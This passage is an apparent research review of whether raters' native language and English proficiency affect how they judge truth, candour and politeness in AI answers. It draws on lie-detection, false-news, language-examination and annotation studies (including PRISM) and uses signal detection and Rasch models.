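Such conventions can change quickly. Bardovi-Harlig describes two surveys, conducted 17 years apart at the same university in Xi'an, China, in which people wrote how they would respond to compliments. In the first, published in 1993, 95.7% of responses rejected the compliment. In the second, 62.6% accepted it. A developer who used the earlier survey to adjust Chinese raters' scores would have been correcting for a habit that many of them no longer had.

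Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues describe an earlier definition by Cheng and colleagues that includes avoiding direct recommendations and hedging instead of giving clear guidance. The candid answer about the houseplant business fits this definition because it hedges its criticism and never tells the user to keep the job. A rater who marked it down as too eager to spare the user's feelings could cite that definition in support.

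## Experiments on detecting lies and false claims

A rater who does not notice that an AI model's answer is false may reward it. Psychologists have used two kinds of experiment to study how well people notice falsehoods. In lie-detection experiments, people watch or listen to speakers and decide who is lying. In experiments on false news, people read headlines or articles and rate their accuracy.

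### Discernment and response bias

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each read 100 false statements and 100 true ones. Ana calls 70 of the false statements and 30 of the true ones false. Ben also calls 30 of the true statements false, but catches only 60 of the false ones. Ben is worse at telling true from false, and also says "true" more often (110 times out of 200, compared with Ana's 100).

Psychologists separate these two differences with signal detection theory. It assumes that every statement gives the reader an impression of how false it is. Impressions vary, but false statements seem more false on average, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reader picks a cut-off and calls everything beyond it false.

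Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d' (say "d prime"):

d' = z(share of false statements called false) − z(share of true statements called false)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. Ana's d' is therefore about 1.05 and Ben's about 0.78, compared with 0 for someone who guesses.

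Response bias is where a reader puts the cut-off. The usual measure, c, is minus the average of the two z values. It is 0 for Ana, who leans neither way, and 0.14 for Ben, who leans slightly towards "true". The table adds two more invented readers.

| Reader | False statements called false | True statements called false | Discernment (d') | Response bias (c) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
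| Ana | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Ben, less discerning | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Carla, more trusting | 60% | 21% | 1.06 | 0.28 | 70% |
| David, more suspicious | 79% | 40% | 1.06 | −0.28 | 70% |

Carla is as discerning as Ana but believes as many false statements as Ben does. Ben and Carla would therefore have the same result in an experiment that reported only how often people believed false statements.

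In the film experiment by Grant and colleagues, participants were more suspicious in English than in Mandarin, but they distinguished the narrator's true statements from false ones almost as well. Based on how often they accepted each kind of statement, d' was about 0.39 in English and 0.42 in Mandarin.

In preference data, where a rater compares two answers, a general readiness to believe applies to both and largely cancels out, as severity does, but poor discernment does not. If a rater sees a true answer next to a false one and picks whichever seems less false, signal detection theory predicts that Ana will pick the true answer 77% of the time and Ben 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for being true would be about 1.21 from Ana's choices and 0.89 from Ben's. Response bias distorts the results more when raters score answers one at a time or mark individual sentences as errors.

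### Whose language is foreign?

Most lie-detection experiments that involve a second language vary the speaker's language. The review *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non‐native speakers versus native speakers* (2022) found 11 studies that compared judgements of native and non-native speakers. In most of them, observers leaned towards judging non-native speakers as lying and native speakers as truthful.

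Speaking a foreign language can make an honest person look dishonest. In *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues (2018) held mock border interviews in English with 52 people, half of them non-native speakers. Some interviewees gave their real identity and others gave a false one. The non-native speakers reported feeling more nervous and making more mental effort than the native speakers, and they watched their own behaviour more. Observers often mistake signs of nervousness for signs of lying.

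These findings matter to police officers and border guards, but they are little help in understanding people who rate AI answers. Current models write fluent English and have no foreign accent, so any difficulty with the language would be the rater's.

### Changing the judge's language

In one experiment, 284 native and non-native speakers of English watched recordings of 30 native and non-native speakers lying or telling the truth about cheating on a test, and decided who was being truthful. The recordings came from *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers* (Da Silva and Leach, 2013).

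There are two conflicting accounts of how these observers judged speakers. The thesis *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection* reports that observers with weaker English were more likely to judge speakers truthful. *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non‐native Speakers' Deception* (Leach, Snellings and Gazaille, 2017), which appears to be the journal version of the same experiment, reports that more proficient observers were more likely to do so. The journal article is later and peer-reviewed, which is some reason to prefer it, but neither account is a good enough reason for a developer to adjust anyone's ratings.

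According to both accounts, observers' proficiency had no apparent effect on discernment, but observers did better with native speakers than with non-native ones. A small effect of proficiency could still have gone unnoticed, because people have little skill at this task for weak English to reduce. Across many experiments, average accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, went further and used observers who could not understand the speakers. They played 12 recordings in German, seven of which contained lies, to 123 psychology students in Sydney who did not speak German fluently. The speakers talked about subjects such as music, abortion and skipping school. The students judged 45.4% of the recordings correctly, significantly worse than guessing.

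Law and colleagues also report that the students gave the verdict "truth" 49% of the time. Together, the two figures imply that the students judged about 47% of the lies and 57% of the true accounts to be lies, which gives a d' of roughly −0.25. Not knowing a language should push discernment towards zero, not below it, so the recordings are the more likely cause of the negative value. Law and colleagues suggest that some honest speakers may have looked shifty and some liars sincere. The share of students who misjudged a recording ranged from 30% to 81%.

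A second group of 117 people in Germany judged 18 recordings in their own language and got 55.7% right, slightly better than guessing. Understanding the words may not explain the ten-point gap between the groups, because only three recordings appeared in both experiments. The German observers were also nine years older on average and came from the general public.

The clearest result is that individual observers performed inconsistently across recordings. Law and colleagues measured this consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want about 0.7. It was 0.15 in Sydney and 0.03 in Germany, so how well a person did on some recordings barely predicted how they would do on the rest. Differences between speakers, though, were very consistent, at 0.94 and 0.97. A developer who used a test like this to pick raters who are good at spotting lies would be choosing nearly at random.

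### False news in a foreign language

Experiments with written claims are closer to what raters do, because the reader has only the text and can reread it.

*People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that using a foreign language makes people worse at spotting false claims. In two experiments, a total of 570 proficient bilinguals judged true and false headlines in both their native and their foreign language. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

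People found false headlines more believable in the foreign language in both experiments. They found true headlines less believable in the experiment on international news and equally believable in the one on more local news, so their discernment was worse in both. Using a signal detection model, Muda and colleagues attributed the change to lower sensitivity to the truth rather than a different strategy for answering. In terms of the invented readers, people moved from Ana towards Ben rather than Carla.

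Fernández-López and Perea (2020), in *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does*, expected a foreign language to make people more analytical and so less likely to believe fake stories. In two experiments with university students, it made no difference. Both experiments gave support for the absence of an effect, which Bayesian analysis can measure and an ordinary significance test cannot. Since the finding concerns only belief in fake stories, it cannot show whether the students became better or worse at telling true stories from fake ones. It conflicts with the higher belief in false headlines that Muda and colleagues found.

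A third experiment took place in Ukraine over ten weeks in 2024. Each week, the researchers chose five popular news articles less than a day old. In total, 1,897 people each rated five articles from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), and the researchers randomly showed each article in Ukrainian or Russian. Three professional fact-checkers assessed the same 50 articles. They classed 37 as true and 10 as false or misleading, and could not decide about three.

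Reading a false or misleading article in their less preferred language lowered people's belief in it by an average of 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. That average combines a fall of 0.18 points among people who preferred Ukrainian and read in Russian with a rise of 0.15 points among people who preferred Russian and read in Ukrainian. Belief in true articles fell slightly overall, by 0.09 points, and discernment barely changed. Among those who preferred Russian, discernment was worse in Ukrainian in the main analysis but not in every alternative analysis.

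| Experiment | Readers | Material | Belief in false items in the foreign or less preferred language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muda and colleagues | 570 proficient bilinguals | headlines | higher |
| Fernández-López and Perea | university students | news stories | no difference |
| Ukraine, 2024 | 1,897 people, mostly fluent in both languages | full articles | lower for those who preferred Ukrainian, higher for those who preferred Russian |

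### What could explain the clash

Language proficiency is the most obvious possible explanation. Almost everyone in the Ukrainian researchers' pilot survey said they were highly proficient in both languages, which would explain why the researchers found little harm to discernment if poor comprehension is the cause. Comprehension could also explain the results for international news. A reader who is unsure what a headline means will give it a middling rating, which raises the ratings of false headlines and lowers those of true ones. Readers may already have known that the true local stories were true, so they did not depend on the wording.

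However, none of the three main results compares readers of different proficiency, and the participants in the experiments by Muda and colleagues were already proficient. If poor comprehension reduced their discernment, weaker readers would presumably do worse. Reading in a foreign language may also reduce discernment in some other way.

The evidence does not support the rival explanations, that a foreign language weakens emotion or makes readers more careful. If it worked by weakening emotion, its effect should depend on how emotional the news is. Muda and colleagues found no such link with how arousing people thought the headlines were. Fernández-López and Perea did find that stories with more negative emotion were more credible, but this held in both languages. The effect that Muda and colleagues found also did not depend on cognitive reflection, a person's tendency to question the first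 answer that comes to mind. Białek, who worked on these experiments, had previously found that people reason less well on logic problems in a foreign language.

Politics probably explains most of the Ukrainian result. Although the two groups moved in opposite directions, both believed false articles more when they were in Ukrainian. During a war with Russia, readers may have used an article's language as a clue to who was behind it. That would be a response bias caused by the language's political associations, and a language test would not detect it.

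A similar effect could influence ratings in English. A rater in Manila or Cairo might trust an answer more because they associate English with international science, or less because they associate it with foreign propaganda. This would mostly cancel out when a rater compares two English answers, but it could distort a comparison between raters who judged English answers and raters who judged translations of them.

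The type of text may matter too. A headline is a single sentence, so misreading one word can change the whole claim. A story or article usually repeats its main point and adds context, so a weaker reader has several chances to understand it. That could be why headlines produced an effect and longer stories did not. AI answers are often long, but they can resemble headlines in this respect, because the error may be a single figure that no later sentence repeats.

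Muda and colleagues' result deserves the most weight on discernment, because they measured it directly and compared each person with themselves, so country, education and personality could not produce the difference. They found that people judge claims less well in a foreign language than in their own, but a developer needs to know whether non-native speakers judge English claims less well than native speakers do. A well-informed non-native rater could lose some discernment in English and still judge better than a native speaker who knows little about the subject.

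In the Ukrainian experiment, researchers also gave half the participants Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Belief in false or misleading articles fell by 0.12 points, but belief in true articles fell by about as much, so the tips made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true articles from false ones. Telling raters to be sceptical could have the same effect.

### True statements that mislead

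These experiments include few statements that are true but misleading, which are the hardest for raters. A signal detection analysis needs items that are clearly true or clearly false, and misleading truths are hard to classify. In the surveyor's report example, a typical experiment would label the sentence about the boiler's 2022 inspection as true, although it omits the 2025 failure. Readers would then be marked correct for accepting the sentence and incorrect for objecting to it.

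The lie-detection experiments have the same limitation. Speakers denied cheating, gave a false name or described an opinion they did not hold. Only the Ukrainian experiment included misleading material, and the fact-checkers grouped it with false material. With ten articles in that combined category, nobody can tell whether people reacted differently to misleading and false ones.

A rater could be able to tell false answers from accurate ones but not misleading answers from accurate ones. For example, a rater who objects to 70% of false answers, 30% of misleading ones and 30% of fully accurate ones has a d' of 1.05 for false answers, the same as Ana, but a d' of zero for misleading ones. This rater would pass a screening test made up of outright falsehoods.

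Weak English may matter more for misleading statements than for false ones. To reject "The boiler has never failed an inspection", a rater needs to understand a plain sentence and find the 2025 result in the report. With the sentence about 2022, the rater can also miss the implication, which seems to happen more often at lower proficiency. No experiment described here has measured how large this effect is.

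A fairly simple, direct test would give native and non-native raters three answers to the same question, all based on the same report: one accurate and complete, one true but misleading, and one false. Raters would say what each answer leads the user to believe, and then whether the report supports that belief. If non-native raters did as well as native raters on false answers but worse on misleading ones, the problem would be understanding implied meaning. If they did worse on both by the same amount, the more likely causes would be difficulty reading the report or a lack of relevant knowledge. The test needs accurate answers because without them, a rater who objected to everything would seem to be good at detecting deception.

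### Text without a face or an accent

Removing a non-native speaker's voice can make their lies easier to detect. In their second experiment, Akehurst and colleagues had 128 people assess the border interviews as video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a written transcript. When the interviewee was a non-native speaker, assessors told liars from truth-tellers better with silent video or a transcript than when they could hear the accent. Like the assessors who read a transcript, someone who rates a chatbot's answer has no accent to distract them.

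Text also removes facial and vocal clues that sometimes help people detect lies. Law and colleagues cite research in which people with aphasia, a condition that impairs language, detected lies better than people without it, presumably by paying attention to faces and voices. Non-native observers might get the same advantage from a video, but not from an AI answer, where the only clues are the content and the wording. According to Law and colleagues, trained analysis of what people say has reached 71% accuracy in detecting lies, compared with the usual 50% or so.

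An AI model can be wrong without intending to deceive, and it shows no nervousness when it is, so even its wording may give no sign of the error. A false date can appear in a sentence as smooth as the one before it. To catch the error, the rater has to know the right date, look it up or notice that it contradicts another part of the answer. NVIDIA's raters could search the web, which would help both native and non-native raters if they did it.

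In *You Had Better Check the Facts*, Dankova compared the clues that native and non-native English readers use to judge whether a machine wrote a text. Participants from Facebook groups read excerpts of medical news and guessed whether a person or GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written each one. The main comparison was between 88 native speakers and 40 non-native speakers at C1 or C2 level. The typical native speaker classified five of six excerpts correctly, and the typical non-native speaker classified four correctly.

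The non-native readers were more suspicious and mistook more of the human texts for machine-written ones. Dankova suggests they worried that their English would make them easier to fool. For both groups, the most reliable clues were factual errors and contradictions within the text. The five people with intermediate English did significantly worse than the others, but that group is too small to conclude much from.

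Deciding who wrote a text is a different task from deciding whether it is true, and GPT-2 made obvious mistakes that current models rarely make. The experiment is still a useful warning about response bias. The advanced readers leaned towards suspicion, whereas the thesis on lie detection reports that people with weaker English tended to be more trusting. Someone's level of English does not seem to determine whether they lean towards suspicion or trust.

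Akehurst and colleagues note that people tend to believe a message more if it is easier to take in, which is one explanation for the distrust of foreign accents. The same could apply to text. For a B2 reader, a sentence with three subordinate clauses may have an effect similar to that of an accent. If so, such a rater would trust a false answer in simple English more than a true one in complicated English, while a native speaker might find both easy. This bias would affect comparisons because it favours one of the two answers, whereas a general lean towards "true" would cancel out. Researchers could test it by giving raters the same claims in simple and complicated wording.

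Repetition also makes claims more believable. In *Truth-by-repetition across languages*, De keersmaecker, Unkelbach and Roets (2024) found that repeating a claim raised belief in it as much in a non-native language as in a native one, even when the language changed between the first reading and the second. They ran five experiments with 1,344 people in Belgium, Spain, the United States and Mexico.

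In *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect*, Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues (2018) found the same within a single session for Hungarian and German speakers reading English. When the German speakers saw the statements again two weeks later, repetition had less effect in English than in German. Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that people forget the content of foreign-language statements sooner.

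Repetition could matter when raters rank many answers to the same request, as InstructGPT's did. A rater who read the same false claim in five answers within minutes would probably find it more plausible by the end. The experiments suggest that this would affect native and non-native raters about equally. Hiring only native speakers would not prevent it, but having raters check the claim before they read the other answers might.

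## Score records from language examinations

Language researchers were comparing native and non-native judges by the 1980s. Around that time, examinations began to rely more on essays and interviews, which need human raters. Exam scores can decide whether someone gets a university place. Candidates do not choose their raters, and the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) warns that this "luck of the draw" can make results unfair, because some raters are more lenient than others.

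*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analysed one sitting of a German-language examination for applicants to universities in Germany. Twenty-nine experienced teachers scored the essays of 1,359 candidates. The teachers differed greatly in severity, even though the organisers had selected, trained and monitored them.

Eckes also cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies that covered many kinds of rating. On average, differences between raters accounted for 37% of the variation in scores, and for 49% when raters had to infer a quality instead of observing it. Raters must infer tact and candour, so AI developers should expect their raters to differ a great deal, whatever languages they speak.

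### Separating the rater from the essay

A low average score does not prove that a rater is severe, because that rater may have received weak essays. Examiners usually deal with this by using the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. A facet is anything in the testing situation that could affect scores, such as the candidate, the task or the rater. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives an equation that, in simplified notation, reads:

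log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that the candidate gets score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of score k−1. B is the candidate's ability, D is the task's difficulty and C is the rater's severity. F_k is the step threshold, or how hard it is to move up from score k−1 to score k. The left-hand side is a log-odds, like the reward differences in the houseplant example, and testers call its unit a logit.

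Suppose a candidate has an ability of 1.0, the task has a difficulty of 0.4, the step threshold is 0.6 and the rater's severity is 0. The log-odds are then 0, so a candidate who gets one of these two scores is equally likely to get either. If the rater is 0.3 logits more severe, the log-odds fall to −0.3 and the chance of the higher score falls from 50% to about 43%.

C is the same whenever one rater scores two essays on the same task, which is why severity cancels out in a comparison.

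The model also assumes that every rater, however severe, is more likely to pass a better candidate than a worse one, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. This is a strong assumption, and a rater who systematically misreads veiled criticism would violate it.

Researchers look for such raters by checking how far the actual scores differ from the model's predictions. One check, infit, measures how erratic a rater is and has an expected value of 1. A value above about 1.5 suggests erratic scoring, and a value below about 0.5 suggests scoring that is too predictable, as when a rater gives nearly everyone a middle score. Researchers also use bias analysis to look for raters who are unusually severe or lenient on particular tasks or with particular candidates.

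### Comparing native and non-native examiners

*An investigation into variability of tasks and teacher-judges* (Kim, 2005) compared 12 Canadian and 12 Korean teachers of English. All 24 scored the same recordings of ten students doing eight speaking tasks, such as describing a graph or congratulating someone. The teachers used a four-point scale but had no criteria for what to look for. The study produced 1,727 usable scores.

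The average severity was 0.58 logits for the Canadian teachers and 0.51 for the Korean teachers, which is not a significant difference. One Canadian and two Korean teachers scored erratically by the infit measure. Neither group was unusually severe or lenient on any task. Because there were so few teachers and they varied a lot, there could still be a true gap of about half a logit in either direction.

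In *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, Bogorevich had 23 North American and 23 Russian teachers score 75 recordings by speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Russian. They used the marking guide for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The two groups were almost equally consistent. The North Americans were more severe by 0.24 logits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

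These gaps are small compared with the differences between individual raters. The table shows what each gap would mean for a borderline response, one that a rater midway between the two being compared would be equally likely to give the higher or the lower of two neighbouring scores.

| Comparison | Gap in severity (logits) | Chance of the higher score, more lenient side | Chance of the higher score, more severe side |
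|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian and Korean teachers, average (Kim) | 0.07 | 51% | 49% |
| North American and Russian teachers, average (Bogorevich) | 0.24 | 53% | 47% |
| Most lenient and most severe teacher (Kim) | 2.24 | 75% | 25% |
| Most lenient and most severe essay rater (Eckes) | 4.26 | 89% | 11% |

The size of a logit depends partly on the test, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The extremes of a group are also always further apart than the averages of two subgroups within it. But even a typical teacher in Kim's experiment was about 0.6 logits from the average, roughly eight times the gap between Canadians and Koreans. An examination board could therefore have learned almost nothing about a teacher's severity from knowing that the teacher was Korean.

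In *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*, Johnson and Lim (2009) used scores from the Michigan English Language Assessment Battery (MELAB). Most of its raters were native speakers. Of the other four, two had Spanish as their first language, one had Korean, and one had grown up with both Filipino and a variety of Chinese. Johnson and Lim divided the candidates into 21 language groups and checked whether any rater favoured or penalised particular groups. The biases were all very small and had no pattern related to language.

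Four people are too few to represent non-native raters in general, especially since an examination board had already chosen them. Johnson and Lim also adjusted for each rater's severity before measuring bias, so their result is about favouritism and does not show whether the four were more severe overall.

### Why other studies disagree

Other researchers have found clear differences in both directions. Rao and Liu, in *An investigation into native and non-native teachers' assessment*, report that native teachers gave higher scores than non-native teachers to every essay in a set by Chinese students. Bogorevich lists four studies in which non-native raters were more severe, one in which native raters were more severe, and two that found no difference. This count gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and the experiments also differ in whether the raters were teachers, had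 training or used a marking guide.

Teaching experience is one of several factors besides language that could explain the differences. In *Teaching Experience and Evaluation of Second-Language Students' Writing*, Shi, Wang and Wen had 46 teachers in mainland China score ten essays. The most experienced teachers gave significantly lower scores to four of the essays. If the non-native teachers in a study have taught longer than the native ones, they could seem more severe for that reason alone.

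Raters' country and marking scheme can also affect how severely they score. In *Comparing the outcomes of two different approaches to CEFR-based rating* (Holzknecht, Huhta and Lamprianou, 2018), three Finnish and six Austrian raters judged 100 English texts by Austrian pupils. The Austrians were slightly more lenient, but they were also assessing pupils from their own country and using a different scale. None of the Finnish raters was a native speaker of English, so researchers who compared only the Finns with native speakers might have attributed the Finns' severity to language.

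Native speakers also differ from one another in severity. Bogorevich describes a 2005 comparison of raters from four English-speaking countries, in which the Americans were the most lenient and the British the most severe. So whether non-native raters look severe could depend on which native speakers a researcher compares them with.

In *Effects of Raters' L1, Assessment Experience, and Teaching Experience on their Assessment* (2023), Ishikawa had 60 raters with many first languages score 60 Chinese, Japanese and Thai students, who each had to persuade a stubborn supervisor to let them keep a part-time job. The group that Ishikawa describes as native or near-native gave the Chinese students lower scores than any other group of raters did, and gave the Japanese students higher scores than any other group did.

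The experiment is a weak test of native against non-native judgment because 15 of the 17 people in that group had Filipino as their first language and only two had English. Ishikawa also required every rater to keep their average score between 40% and 60%, which would have hidden most differences in overall severity. The experiment still provides evidence that groups of raters reacted differently to particular students, but those differences did not consistently separate native from non-native speakers.

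### Leniency toward a familiar accent

The clearest difference in Bogorevich's larger experiment was that the Russian teachers were 0.54 logits more lenient toward Russian speakers than the North Americans were. A response with a 43% chance of the higher score from an average North American would have a 57% chance from an average Russian teacher. The gap was only 0.14 logits for Arabic speakers and 0.12 for Chinese speakers. The result for Russian speakers was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it was one of three comparisons, so it is only moderately strong evidence.

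Raters can be more lenient toward a candidate without sharing the candidate's first language. In *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation* (Winke, Gass and Myford, 2011), 107 raters, most of whom had learned Chinese, Korean or Spanish as a second language, scored 432 speech samples from 72 people taking the TOEFL speaking test. Raters who had learned Spanish were more lenient toward Spanish speakers, and those who had learned Chinese were more lenient toward Chinese speakers. The experiment did not compare native with non-native raters, but it suggests that familiarity with an accent can be enough to make raters more lenient.

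In a smaller experiment, Bogorevich asked five American and five Russian teachers to think aloud while scoring (*Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters*). The Russians said that a Russian accent "did not hurt their ears", but that trying to understand Arabic and Chinese speakers tired them. They worried that this made their scores inaccurate, although the Russian and American teachers did not differ in severity.

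Raters do not always favour students who share their first language. Ishikawa reports that only the Thai raters did, but in Ishikawa's own figures the Chinese raters also gave the Chinese students a higher average (120 out of 200) than any other group of raters did (111 to 119). The Japanese raters did not favour the Japanese students. Ishikawa also describes a 2017 experiment in which Korean students judged other Koreans' English more harshly than international students did.

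Most of this leniency should not carry over to written answers from AI models, but familiarity could still affect how well raters understand users. If a Russian speaker writes a request in English with Russian word order, a Russian-speaking rater may understand more easily what the user wants, and so judge better whether the answer provides it.

### Similar totals for different reasons

Two raters can give the same score for different reasons. In the TOEFL speaking guide, a score of 3 can come from ten combinations of marks for delivery, language use and topic development. A fluent speaker with thin content and a halting speaker with a good argument can therefore get the same score.

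Two groups of raters can be equally severe but give different reasons for their scores. Zhang and Elder (2011), in *Judgments of oral proficiency by non-native and native English speaking teacher raters*, asked 19 native and 20 non-native teachers to score videos from a national speaking test for Chinese college students. The teachers gave each student a score from 1 to 5 without the official marking guide and then explained their scores. The groups were equally severe, but the non-native teachers commented more on grammar and other linguistic resources. The native teachers commented on a wider range of abilities, including how students interacted and how they coped when they lacked a word.

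The official marking scheme could partly explain this. It weights accuracy and range of language at 1.2, and flexibility and appropriateness at 0.8. Chinese teachers who knew the test may have kept these priorities even without the guide in front of them. If so, the difference would reflect the test's instructions more than the teachers' first language.

Shi (2001), in *Native- and nonnative-speaking EFL teachers' evaluation of Chinese students' English writing*, also found that native and non-native teachers gave similar total scores for different reasons. Shi recommended workshops where each group could learn what the other expects from a text.

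In Kim's experiment, the teachers' 3,295 written comments also showed different priorities.

| Subject of comment | Canadian teachers | Korean teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Language use | 1,411 (66.5%) | 706 (60.2%) |
| Organisation and development | 294 (13.8%) | 223 (19.0%) |
| Content | 247 (11.6%) | 137 (11.7%) |
| Fulfilling the task | 95 (4.5%) | 48 (4.1%) |
| Social appropriateness | 76 (3.6%) | 58 (4.9%) |
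| Total | 2,123 | 1,172 |

The Canadians devoted a larger share of their comments to language and the Koreans a larger share to organisation. This seems to contradict Zhang and Elder's results, but Kim counted fluency and pronunciation as language use, while Zhang and Elder counted at least fluency separately. *Comparing Native and Nonnative Teachers' Evaluations of Error Seriousness*, Schmitt's survey of teachers in Japan, found that Japanese teachers judged grammatical errors more harshly than their native-speaking colleagues did. A narrow focus on grammar may therefore be more typical of non-native teachers than a broad interest in language is.

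Comments also don't reliably show what determined a score. The Canadians wrote nearly twice as many as the Koreans, so they mentioned organisation more often even though it made up a smaller share of their comments than of the Koreans'. A rater can write three remarks about verb endings but base the score on the argument.

Still, a difference in weights could greatly affect preference data. Suppose two groups of raters both give the flattering houseplant answer 3 out of 10 for candour and 8 for warmth, and the candid answer 9 for candour and 4 for warmth. One group bases 70% of the overall score on candour and 30% on warmth, and the other does the reverse.

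| | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who put 70% on candour | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Raters who put 70% on warmth | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The usual finding that native and non-native examiners are about equally severe offers AI developers little reassurance, because two groups of raters can have the same average score and still prefer opposite answers. Comparing only their severity would show no difference, but a reward model would learn something different from each group.

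Different weights rarely cause this much trouble in examinations because candidates who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. If one student deserves 3 for both grammar and organisation and another deserves 9 for both, raters will give them 3 and 9 overall whatever weights they use. The students in Kim's experiment also ranged widely in ability, by about nine logits, so most of them were easy to rank. Zhang and Elder's raters agreed closely on which students were better, though they gave different reasons. Two AI answers, however, may be of similar overall quality, with one warmer and the other more candid, and the choice between them can then depend entirely on how much weight a rater gives to each quality.

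### Judging social appropriateness

Of these experiments, Kim's congratulation task comes closest to testing how examiners judge politeness. To do it well, a student needed correct English and words that suited the occasion and the listener. The Korean teachers devoted a larger share of their comments to social appropriateness than the Canadians did (by 12.9 percentage points) and a smaller share to language use (by 10.5 points).

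This differs from the video experiment with learners and teachers in Hungary, where the teachers thought grammatical errors were more serious than inappropriate lines. Korean verb endings change with the listener's status, so Korean teachers may be used to noticing whether language suits the listener. The task could also explain the difference, since a teacher who hears a congratulation is likely to think about manners. Kim did not test either explanation and considered it too early to speculate about causes.

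The two groups did not differ significantly in how severely they scored the congratulations, but the Canadians gave the middle scores, 2 and 3, to students across a wider range of ability (4.0 logits, compared with 3.0 for the Koreans). This suggests that the Koreans gave very low or very high scores more readily. These estimates are imprecise because they come from ten students doing one task.

The comments show that the Korean teachers thought about appropriateness, but not whether they agreed with the Canadians about which congratulations were appropriate. To find out, a researcher could have both groups score only the politeness of a set of grammatically correct requests and refusals. If the groups ranked them differently, neither grammar nor overall severity could explain the difference.

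### From examiners to AI raters

Examiners judge different qualities from those that concern AI developers. The TOEFL guide covers delivery, language and the development of ideas, and a student can get full marks for a well-argued opinion they don't hold. Accuracy came up in Kim's experiment when students had to describe a picture or graph, which the teachers could check the descriptions against. But the teachers were looking for learners' mistakes, not for wording that was true but misleading.

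Most of the non-native examiners were experienced teachers, and some had passed an examination board's selection process. Native and non-native raters without such experience may differ more. Ishikawa describes a 2019 study of untrained raters in which their attitudes and backgrounds, especially whether they were native speakers, explained about 20% of the variation in scores. Those raters were judging speech, so accents may have contributed to the result.

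Several teachers in Bogorevich's think-aloud experiment said they tended to give higher scores to speakers who sounded confident, because confidence made them seem more proficient and their mistakes easier to overlook. This habit could carry over to text, where it would favour boosters over hedges. Bogorevich does not report whether it was more common among the Americans or the Russians.

The most important difference between rating student essays and rating AI answers is probably how hard the text is for the rater. The students in Ishikawa's experiment ranged from A2 to B2 or slightly above, and an experienced English teacher usually knows more English than they do. AI models write at least as well as most of their raters, and a B2 rater may have to judge an answer without knowing enough English to catch its hints. Non-native examiners can judge an intermediate student's essay very well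 without facing that problem.

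## Annotation studies that compare rater groups

Annotation studies are more like AI preference data than examinations are. Their raters judge short texts for tone, offence or meaning, and are often recruited through the same websites that AI researchers use. The most direct test would compare how good each rater's English is with which AI answers that rater prefers. One public dataset, PRISM, includes both, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

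### What PRISM could show

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the survey website Prolific. Participants filled in a survey that included a question about their English proficiency, and then held about six conversations with AI models. In each conversation, they wrote the opening message, saw up to four models' answers and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Participants had no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

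In their main analyses, Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by region, age, gender and ethnicity, not by English proficiency. Model rankings differed somewhat by region. Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Weaker English is only one possible reason for these differences. Rankings also depended on what people talked about, and those from samples of 100 participants varied a good deal by chance.

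A reanalysis shows how a researcher could use the same data to study proficiency. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, took 29,347 of the ratings and estimated how much each of twelve features of an answer added to its score. In simplified form, their model is:

rating = baseline for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model + effect of the position on screen

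The baseline accounts for how severe a rater is, so the weights come only from comparisons between answers to the same message. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the request added 3.7 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Cautious phrases added almost nothing (0.05 points).

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people reward the qualities they say they value, so they let each weight vary with a person's stated priorities. Replacing those priorities with English proficiency would test several of the mechanisms described earlier. If weaker readers rely on features that are easy to spot, they should give length more weight than stronger readers. It would also be useful to split the weight for caution by group, because an average near zero could mean that hardly anyone cares about caveats,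 or that one group rewards them and another marks them down.

Such a test would be limited because proficiency in PRISM is self-reported and everyone knew enough English to take part. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so finding no difference would not cover the long answers that current models often write. The researcher would have to compare people within one country and allow for their choice of topic, because length mattered more in conversations about controversial topics.

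*PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 of the participants and again reported English proficiency among their characteristics. The second round might help show whether those with weaker English are less consistent over time.

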